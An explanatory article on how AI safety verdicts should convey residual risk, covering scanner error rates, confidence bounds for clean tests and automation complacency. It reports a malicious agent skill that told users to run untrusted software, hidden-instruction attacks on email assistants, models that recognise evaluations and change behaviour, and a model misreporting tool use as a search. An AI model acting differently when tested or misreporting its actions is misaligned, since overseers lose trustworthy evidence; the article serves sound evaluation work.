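# How Safety Verdicts on AI Systems Should Communicate Residual Risk to Decision Makers

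## What a safety verdict says and what risk remains after it

A safety verdict is the stated result of a safety assessment of an AI system or one of its components. Scanners, testing teams, developers and auditors produce these verdicts, which range from a one-word label to a report of several hundred pages. Other people rely on them to decide whether to install, buy, deploy or permit the system. No assessment finds everything, so a pass always leaves some risk, and the form of the verdict affects whether the reader notices that risk.

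Suppose a person wants an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) to follow share prices. People extend agents with "skills", small folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts, which the agent reads and follows with its own privileges. The person finds a skill called "Yahoo Finance" on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The antivirus result shows no issues, and the person has to decide whether to install the skill.

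That skill was real. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines at once, found that no engine flagged it. The engines found no malware because it was not in the package, which contained almost no code. Instead, the package's written instructions told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source before the skill would work. VirusTotal's newer tool, which uses a language model to read the whole package, caught this.

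ClawHub adopted VirusTotal's scans in February 2026. Its software now automatically approves a skill if the language model's verdict is "benign", adds a warning to a suspicious one and blocks a malicious one, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). When OpenClaw announced the change, it told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe" and warned that a carefully written instruction to the agent could still get through. That warning appeared in a blog post, while the skill's own page shows the scan result and a link to the full report.

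### The basic terms

The decision maker is whoever acts on the verdict. ClawHub has two decision makers, the marketplace and the user. The marketplace's software approves a skill judged benign without human review, and the user then installs it.

A decision maker over-trusts a verdict when they act as if the risk is lower than the evidence behind the verdict supports. Installing "Yahoo Finance" because of the antivirus result alone would have been over-trust, even if the skill had turned out to be harmless, because the antivirus engines had never assessed the skill's instructions. It might not have been over-trust to install it on a spare machine with no passwords or private files.

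A false negative is an unsafe item that the test cleared. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe items that a test flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe items that it clears. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, measured both for six skill scanners. The best overall of the scanners that marketplaces use missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones, so its sensitivity was 95.1% and its specificity was 82.2%. For some of the false negatives in the study, the scanner had detected the malicious behaviour but then rated it too mild to block or dismissed it on review.

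The base rate is the share of items that are unsafe before testing. About 60% of the skills in that study's test collection were malicious, since researchers need many malicious examples to measure a scanner. An earlier survey of public marketplaces, cited by Yang and colleagues, confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or roughly one in 630. When Yang and colleagues rechecked those 157 by a stricter definition, they agreed on only 95. The risk that remains after a skill passes the same scanner can therefore vary greatly depending on where the skill came from.

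### Two meanings of residual risk

Engineers and regulators use "residual risk" to mean the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Blood services and geneticists use it to mean the chance that something is wrong even though a test found nothing. Both meanings apply to AI systems, so a reader who sees only the phrase cannot tell which one the writer meant.

The engineers' definition of residual risk comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented", and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Guide 51 says every product keeps some residual risk, so it defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". What counts as tolerable depends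 on the context and on society's current values. The guide also warns that the public tends to hear "safe" as protected from all hazards. It advises drafters to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

The EU's AI Act uses the term in the same way. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the Act's text on risk management as consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to adopt safeguards such that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The paragraph sets no numerical limit and does not specify who decides, though a later one requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, so a provider can comply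 fully and still supply a system with other risks that nobody assessed under it.

The buyer is responsible for some of the safeguards. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's protective measures from the residual risk after the user's own. A developer can report the first, but its verdict cannot account for the buyer's decisions, such as whether to give an agent access to the company's payroll.

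Blood services offer the clearest example of the other meaning, the risk left after a clean test. A newly infected donor passes through a "window period" in which tests cannot yet detect the virus. JPAC's *Estimated residual risk for HBV, HCV and HIV* (2025), a statement from the UK transfusion services' advisory committee, estimates that testing misses 1.09 potentially infectious hepatitis B donations per million, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 3.35. The committee found no new hepatitis C infections among repeat donors in the three years it studied, but it reported the risk as "less than 0.01" per million because the true risk is unlikely to be zero. It also states that its hepatitis B figure excludes long-standing hidden infections.

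The size of this risk depends on the people tested as well as on the test. WHO's *Guidelines on estimation of residual risk of HIV, HBV or HCV infections* attribute it to the length of the window period and the rate of new infections among donors. Genetic counsellors reason the same way when they tell patients how likely they are to carry a disease variant after a negative result, a practice that *Narratives before numbers* (Peugh, Hull and Jamal, 2025) describes. *Genetic Counseling and NGS Screening for Recessive LGMD2A Families* reports one family's case, in which the test caught 84% of carriers of a variant for a muscle disease. About one Italian in 103 carried such a variant, so a negative result left a one in 644 chance of being a carrier. The people tested were partners of known carriers, so each couple's risk of having an affected child was one in 2,576, which the counselling afterwards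 aimed to clarify.

The two meanings overlap. The IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk* entry reproduces a definition from the standards body ISO, under which residual risk "can contain unidentified risk", so in principle the engineers' figure includes whatever the tests missed. In practice, an assessor can judge only the hazards that somebody has identified. The quantities also differ, because the chance of a missed fault is a probability, while risk in Guide 51's sense also includes how bad the harm would be. JPAC is careful about this difference and states that its figures "do not represent the risk of transmission" to a patient.

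Someone deciding whether to install an AI component, such as a skill, needs to know about both its safeguards and the test it passed. If the verdict is only "the skill runs in a sandbox and cannot reach your files", they don't know how likely the skill is to be malicious. They also need more than "our scanner misses about 5% of malicious skills", because that leaves out what a missed one could do.

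### Four kinds of document

A developer publishes a model card or system card when it releases a model. Both describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards, but a system card does so at greater length. Companies that build on the model read the card when they choose a supplier, and researchers and regulators read it to check the developer's reasoning. The card reflects the developer's own decision to release, restrict or delay the model.

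A red-team report records what happened when testers tried to break a system's safeguards. The testers may be the developer's staff or outside contractors, and the main readers are the people who can fix the faults or delay the release. In an explainer on AI safety evaluations, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cautions that the term "red-teaming" has taken on several meanings and that results vary with the testers' expertise and even their mood. A buyer who receives such a report should find out who attacked the system and how.

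A third-party audit comes from an organisation independent of the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public information so that they can verify the claims of leading AI companies. Users, investors, insurers and policymakers would rely on the result when deciding whether to adopt, fund, insure or permit a system. Most of them would see a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report.

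A security scan is an automated check of a file or package. Marketplaces and security firms run these scans in large numbers. The reader is usually someone about to install something, who often decides in seconds. ClawHub shows results from several scanners, which seldom agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc and Paz, 2026) compared three scanners and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three.

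### One result in four formats

Any of these documents can give its result as a binary label, a numeric score, a severity tier or a coverage statement. To illustrate the difference with an invented case, a company wants to buy an email assistant and hires a testing firm. The testers hide instructions in English-language emails to make the assistant forward private mail to an outsider, and 6 of their 400 attempts succeed. The assistant asks the user to confirm before it sends mail to a new address, and the testers approve every such request.

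| Format | What the reader sees | What the reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | "Pass" | How many attempts succeeded, and how many the firm would have accepted |
| Numeric score | "Attack success rate: 1.5%" | Which attacks the testers tried, and what the successful ones did |
| Severity tier | "Risk: low" | Whether "low" describes the likelihood, the harm or both, and where "medium" begins |
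| Coverage statement | "We tried 400 times to make version 2.3 forward private mail by hiding instructions in English emails, and 6 attempts worked. Our testers approved every confirmation request, so an attentive user would stop some of these. We did not test attachments, other languages or attackers who adapt after a refusal. Expect occasional leaks from attacks like ours; we have no estimate for the rest." | How often anyone will attack this particular company |

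All four are honest reports of the same test. Only the coverage statement addresses both kinds of residual risk, because it reports both the failures and the gaps in the testing. It also mentions the remaining safeguard. It takes longer to read, which matters to someone choosing among hundreds of skills.

Short formats often hide a choice somebody made for the reader. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, one of the scanners on ClawHub, starts at 100 and subtracts points for each problem according to its severity. It gives no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues had to choose a threshold, and they counted a skill as blocked if it scored 60 or below. One high-severity finding or two medium-severity findings are enough to block a skill. A skill with only one medium-severity finding passes, and a reader who sees only "pass" doesn't learn about that finding.

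A missing label is also ambiguous. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the malware scanner labels files "ok" or "infected". If a file has neither label, the scan may not have started, may still be running, or may have failed, according to the site's *Malware Scanning* page.

### Why a test supports only claims about what it tested

The invented firm can say with confidence that 6 of its 400 attempts succeeded against version 2.3. It can say that about 1.5% of all such attacks would succeed only if it assumes that its hidden instructions resemble the ones real attackers write. It has no evidence about attacks in Spanish or through attachments. It also can't say how much private mail the company will lose, because that depends on how often attackers will try and what the mailboxes hold, and no test of the assistant measures either.

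Medical laboratories face the same limit and tend to state it. *DBS Direct Elution and Multiplex Digital PCR for SMN1 and SMN2 Copy-Number* describes a screening project that tested for one common variant of the cystic fibrosis gene. The paper estimates that this test finds about 53% of carriers in Greece. The counsellors explained that a negative result "excluded only the targeted variant" and recommended a wider test.

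AI evaluators also often cannot test for the harm itself. To assess whether a chatbot would help with a biological attack, they measure something related, such as whether the model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning in a controlled exercise. CSET calls such metrics "proxies for the actual risk" and therefore imperfect measures of it. The error can go either way. A test may overstate the danger by counting a worrying answer that any search engine would also have given. It may understate the danger if the developer tuned the model to do well on a known set of questions, because a good score is then weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

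*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about tests of what a model can do, which developers now use to decide on safeguards and release dates. Capability alone does not show how likely harm is or how severe it would be. Evaluators may also give the model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have, which can make it look less capable than it is. A buyer who is told that a model failed a task in testing therefore cannot assume that it will fail in use, and the assumption becomes less safe as people build better tools around the model.

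A safety verdict also becomes less reliable over time. Developers adjust models and the software around them, and users change their habits, so an audit conclusion that was accurate when written may mislead within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn. Readers can't check whether a verdict still applies if it lacks a version number and a date.

Even a test that matches the buyer's conditions exactly rests on the assumption that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That assumption is safe for a helmet or a blood sample, but not for every AI model. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the International AI Safety Report's finding that some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. More tests of the same kind add little assurance about such a model, because it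 may recognise those as tests too.

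## Calculating the risk that a passing result leaves

An evaluator should calculate the remaining risk before wording a verdict. If the test was a series of attempts to make one system fail, the evaluator needs the highest failure rate consistent with the results. If the test sorted many items into flagged and cleared, as a marketplace scanner does, the evaluator needs the chance that a cleared item is unsafe. Both calculations are simple enough for a spreadsheet, but each rests on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

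### When every trial passes

Suppose a firm makes 300 attempts to trick an email assistant into leaking private mail, and the assistant resists all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate, p, may be higher. If the attempts are independent, the assistant has a 1 − p chance of resisting each one and a (1 − p)^n chance of resisting all n. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 74% chance of resisting all 300, while one that fails once in 100 has a 5% chance.

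The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run becomes that unlikely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this approximation in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for samples larger than 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

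The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test runs would come out clean. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. That chance would also depend on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

Multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate by the number of uses gives a estimate of how many failures could still occur. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same with estimated failure rates. With a bound of 1%, a million uses could still produce about 10,000 failures. There may be far fewer, or none, but 300 trials without a failure are not enough to rule out a number close to that.

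| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

Public safety tests are much smaller than the lower rows require. Kaur (2026) reviewed eight of them in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the largest had 2,100 questions. A clean run on that many gives a bound of 0.14%, or one in 701. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives a bound of 0.57%. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 requests would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

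Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as one that fails 1% of the time, so a clean run is good evidence about whether a developer has halved a 1% failure rate. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass every prompt, so a clean run is hardly evidence at all.

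The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's rate of 0.15%, but this is no reason to think the new agent is 12 times as dangerous. Starting from the old agent's record, Winkler and colleagues estimated the new risk at 0.022%, with a 95% chance that it was below 0.11%. Their method requires a relevant track record and a judgement about how well it applies to the new case. An AI developer may have such a record for a minor update to a model, but is unlikely to have one for a new kind of AI agent.

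### When a few trials fail

The same reasoning works when the test has found some failures. For x failures in n trials, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing x failures or fewer is 5%:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The solution to the equation is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound, which a spreadsheet can compute with BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x). When x = 0, the equation reduces to the earlier formula.

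| Failures in 300 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% |
| 5 | 1.67% | 3.47% |

The invented testing firm in the previous section saw 6 leaks in 400 attempts, an observed rate of 1.5%. The upper bound on that rate is 2.9%, nearly twice as high.

Some reports instead use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives this version for harmful output from a language model. Using the two-sided interval raises the bound for 300 clean trials from 1.0% to 1.2%, so a verdict should state which version it uses.

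The textbook error bar, which is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when no trial fails. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of trials, so it becomes zero and the error bar vanishes, as if the evaluator were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the share was lower for smaller tests.

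Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. That extra width matters when the aim is to rank two models. For a safety verdict, understating the risk is usually the worse mistake, so the exact bound is a reasonable default, and Kaur recommends it.

### When the trials are not independent

These formulas assume that trials are independent. But test writers often produce related prompts by writing ten versions of one attack or filling in a template. If the first version fails to fool the model, the other nine probably will too, so ten passes on related prompts are weaker evidence of safety than ten passes on independent ones.

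Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 prompts then provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.0% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends modelling the dependence directly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families, gives about 1.4% here.

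Running the same 300 prompts ten times does not produce 3,000 independent trials either. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure accuracy on the fixed set very precisely. Accuracy on the wider population needs a larger margin of error, because another set of questions would have given another result. In NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A safety verdict nearly always concerns the wider population, since users write their own prompts.

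Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The developer tried 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The failure rate per prompt is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. When a human expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, the whole exchange is one trial.

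### The chance that a cleared item is unsafe

A scanner examines many different items once each, so its verdict calls for another formula. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Out of all the items, the scanner wrongly clears a share (1 − s)b and rightly clears a share c(1 − b). The chance that a cleared item is unsafe is therefore:

(1 − s)b / ((1 − s)b + c(1 − b))

If a scanner with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 81% checks 1,000 packages, 50 of which are unsafe, it clears about 20 of the unsafe packages and 770 of the safe ones. About 2.5% of the roughly 790 packages labelled clean are therefore unsafe. If 300 of the 1,000 were unsafe, the same scanner would clear 117 unsafe packages and 567 safe ones, and 17% of the clean labels would be wrong.

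| Scanner | Unsafe after a clean result, base rate 5% | Unsafe after a clean result, base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 61%, specificity 81% | 2.5% | 17% |
| Sensitivity 22%, specificity 95% | 4.1% | 26% |

The base rates here are illustrative. The error rates are rounded from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which compared two scanners used on ClawHub with human judgement on 276 skills.

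The same label from the same scanner can thus mean a 2.5% risk in a well-kept company catalogue and a 17% risk in an open marketplace. A vendor that knows only its scanner's error rates cannot calculate this risk for the customer, but it can publish both error rates and let each marketplace supply its own base rate.

Odds make it easier to see how much a clean result is worth. A clean result multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by (1 − s)/c. For the scanner with 61% sensitivity, that factor is 0.48, which roughly halves the odds. For the one with 22% sensitivity, it is 0.82, so the odds barely change despite the scanner's 95% specificity. A scanner that never flagged anything would have 100% specificity, but its clean results would leave the odds unchanged.

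The sensitivity and the base rate must use the same definition of "unsafe". Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged any skill with a concern that warranted human review, a much broader category than malware. Combining their sensitivity figures with the earlier rate of one confirmed malicious skill in about 630 would produce a number that looks precise but has no clear meaning.

The inputs are uncertain too, and using a cautious value for each can make the calculated risk lower than best estimates would. Winkler and colleagues give an example in which one author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%, and using that limit gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using their best estimate of the rate gave a 5.3% chance.

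In the formula for cleared items, lower sensitivity, lower specificity and a higher base rate each raise the calculated risk. Using the worst plausible value for all three at once overstates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%. It is better to calculate with best estimates and then show a range. At a base rate of 5%, the ends of Xiong and Zhang's 95% intervals for the more sensitive scanner give a range of 1.8% to 3.2%. Raising the base rate to 30% changes the result far more than that.

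A marketplace can also measure the risk directly by having people inspect a random sample of cleared items. If they find 5 unsafe items among 300, the exact upper bound on the unsafe share of all cleared items is 3.5%. This method needs no estimate of sensitivity or base rate, but the reviewers must be able to recognise unsafe items.

### Forecasting failures too rare to show up in a test

Few evaluators can run 300,000 independent trials for a single hazard. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate rare failures from much smaller samples.

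Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Instead of recording whether one answer was harmful, they estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but some prompts come much closer to working than others. The method has three steps:

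1. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to predict the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. From at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast the risk from the worst prompt among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. To save computing, in most experiments they measured the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword instead of harmful answers in general. A developer can use forecasts this rough to decide where to test further, but they are too imprecise to be the main figure in a verdict.

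*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt from relatively few samples. The method alters a model's internal activations so that it often gives harmful answers, collects those answers, and weights each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. The weighted average estimates the probability for the original model. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a customer of a closed model does not have.

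Their work also shows that testing one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

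An algorithm by Nazeri and colleagues searches for harmful answers to a given prompt and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total is a guaranteed minimum for that prompt's failure rate, as judged by the chosen classifier. It can show that the failure rate is above zero even when a test reported no failures, but it cannot show that a model is safe.

OpenAI forecasts ordinary misbehaviour by taking recent conversations with an existing model, removing the last reply, having the new model write a replacement and counting the bad ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much further off. In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fixed their forecasts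 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. They predicted that the model would use a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better where rates changed substantially.

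Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. Because sample size still sets a limit, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial testing for rare, severe failures.

Outside evaluators don't have private chat logs, but they can use public ones. OpenAI found that 95% of the predictions made from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

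### What the arithmetic leaves out

Statistical confidence covers only the luck of the draw, and several other sources of error can be larger.

Even OpenAI's large simulation excluded business accounts, API access and conversations with file attachments, so its rates provide little evidence about those uses.

Sampling gives an average over prompts, while an attacker who adapts looks for one that works. If one phrasing in 1,000 always defeats a model's safeguards, a test of 300 random phrasings would miss it 74% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Ordinary rewording can also have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each harmful request, with no attempt at trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one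 in a million to 19%. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more trials of the same kind do not help. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation, and the model labelled nearly all the transcripts from some traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic. Replayed conversations reduce the problem, since GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations.

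**Changes after the test.** Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

**Errors by automated graders.** Large evaluations rely on another AI model to decide which answers are harmful. If the grader catches 80% of harmful answers, 300 trials with no flagged answer give a bound of 0.99% on the rate of failures it can catch. The bound on the rate of all failures is 0.99% divided by 0.8, or 1.24%. Evaluators can estimate the grader's sensitivity by giving it answers that people have already labelled, but the correction fails if the tested model produces harmful answers of a kind the grader tends to miss. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce such answers.

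An evaluator can sometimes adjust for grader errors. The other gaps usually need different evidence, such as adversarial testing by skilled people or monitoring after release, and the evaluator has to describe them in words in the verdict.

### Whether the bounds are falsely precise

Test designers usually write prompts by hand, collect known attacks or generate prompts with another model, rather than drawing them at random from real use. A critic can fairly ask what a 95% bound means when the prompts aren't a random sample, and whether its decimal places only make a guess look more reliable.

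The mathematics supports the critic. Kaur points out that failures may be concentrated in a kind of input that the test almost never includes but real users send all the time. In that case, a clean test places no upper limit on failures in use unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links test results to use. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. That comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

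Even so, a conditional bound is better than none, because it limits what the writer of a verdict can claim. Three hundred clean trials could not rule out a 0.5% failure rate even if they were a perfect random sample, so a firm cannot justify a claim of "fewer than 1 in 10,000" from those trials alone. Stating the bound also makes the missing assumption explicit, so people can debate it. The bound carries over to real use if the test attacks were at least as hard to resist as anything the system will meet there. If the evaluator took the prompts from last month's traffic, it carries over to the extent that next month's traffic is similar.

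*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh (2026)*, which proposes a protocol for AI evaluations, shows how to state such a bound. Its evaluator produced no false positives on 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. The paper limits this bound to its own sampling conditions and describes it as "not a guarantee for unseen component classes". The protocol labels the same result "SAFETY CONFIRMED" because 13.9% is below a tolerance of 20% chosen in advance. A reader who saw only the label would not know that a false-positive rate of one in eight was still possible.

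The objection does hold when a verdict states a bound without its condition. The test can support "below 1% for attacks like the 300 we tried, at 95% confidence", but not "failure rate below 1%". For hazards so rare that no feasible number of trials would give a useful bound, Kaur recommends saying that clean tests cannot certify the system and naming the other evidence behind the decision.

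## Why people stop checking after a passing result

People tend to stop reading verdicts closely when the results are nearly always good, and even a carefully worded verdict is then of little use to them. Psychologists have studied this mostly in flight simulators and use two terms for it. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than is warranted because it usually works. A developer who no longer opens packages because the scanner cleared the last 200 without trouble may be complacent. Automation bias is following an automated aid's advice, or relying on its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A developer shows this bias if they open a package, see an odd instruction and install the package anyway because the scanner cleared it.

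### Experiments on monitoring

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout four 30-minute sessions for some participants, while its performance alternated between good and poor every ten minutes for the others.

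People whose routine had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine varied in reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Some of the constant routines performed poorly the whole time, so a steady record may be enough to make people stop looking, even if it isn't a good one. When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught nearly all of them.

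Those participants saw many failures, whereas a user of a well-run marketplace may rarely meet a malicious package. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a more similar case, in which the automation failed only once. About half of the people who were busy with other tasks noticed the failure.

Some people keep using an aid even while it is failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Riley in which participants could let an automatic aid decide whether a character was a letter or a number. Students used the aid sparingly, but they did not use it less after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid the whole time it was failing.

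### How attention explains it

The single-task result suggests that people stop checking because other tasks need their attention. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey propose that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Someone doing several tasks at once attends to those that need constant work and checks the automated one less often because it usually runs without help. This is a sensible way to cope with a heavy load, but checking less often does no visible harm until the automation fails, so nothing prompts the person to start checking again.

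Incident reports fit this explanation. Among 143 aviation incidents that Gawron discusses, the main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups and in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. A general warning, such as OpenClaw's reminder that a clean scan does not make a skill safe, may therefore not be enough. If a verdict includes a specific gap, such as untested attachments, readers at least know where to look.

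### Whether complacency is only a label

Dekker and Hollnagel objected in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is a folk label rather than an explanation. An investigator learns that a pilot missed a failure, calls the pilot complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. This reasoning is circular and can shift blame from a badly designed system to the person using it.

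The objection applies to careless uses of the word "complacency". A missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks as often as is sensible will miss some. Researchers who defend the concept therefore tie it to attention, which they can measure separately from the outcome, for example by tracking where people look. The experimental results also hold whatever the effect is called, since people doing the same tasks caught far fewer failures when the routine was constant.

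The definition still requires a judgement about how much checking is warranted. Suppose inspecting a cleared package takes half an hour and always reveals whether it is unsafe. If one cleared package in 10,000 is unsafe, a developer would need about 5,000 hours to find one, so skipping the inspection is usually reasonable. If 17% are unsafe, as in the open-marketplace example in the previous section, finding one takes about three hours. A developer who skips the inspection in that case is over-trusting the scanner, unless the package can do very little harm.

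### Why false alarms change how people read a pass

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which is trusting an alarm enough to act when it sounds, and reliance, which is trusting its silence enough not to act. A user who installs a package because the scanner found nothing is relying on the scanner.

In principle, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value), and reliance should depend on the share of clean results that are right (the negative predictive value). The previous section showed how to calculate the chance that a cleared item is unsafe, and the negative predictive value is one minus that chance. But in several experiments, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while missed dangers reduced only reliance.

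In one experiment, 60 students looked at a series of blurred images for two seconds each and judged whether each image contained the digit 3. Before each image, a red or green signal showed whether an automatic aid had detected the digit. For two groups, green was right 90% of the time, while red was right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The students with the more accurate red signal relied on green, but those with the less accurate one showed no measurable reliance on green in their decisions, even though green was equally accurate for both groups. In two further groups, the accuracy of green had no significant effect on how the students responded to red.

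The reason for this asymmetry is unclear. False alarms may be easier to notice than misses, but these students learned after every image whether they had been right. Perhaps people fear a miss more than a false alarm, so any sign that the aid is unreliable makes them stop trusting it when it shows green. The sample was also too small to show that the accuracy of green results has no effect on compliance.

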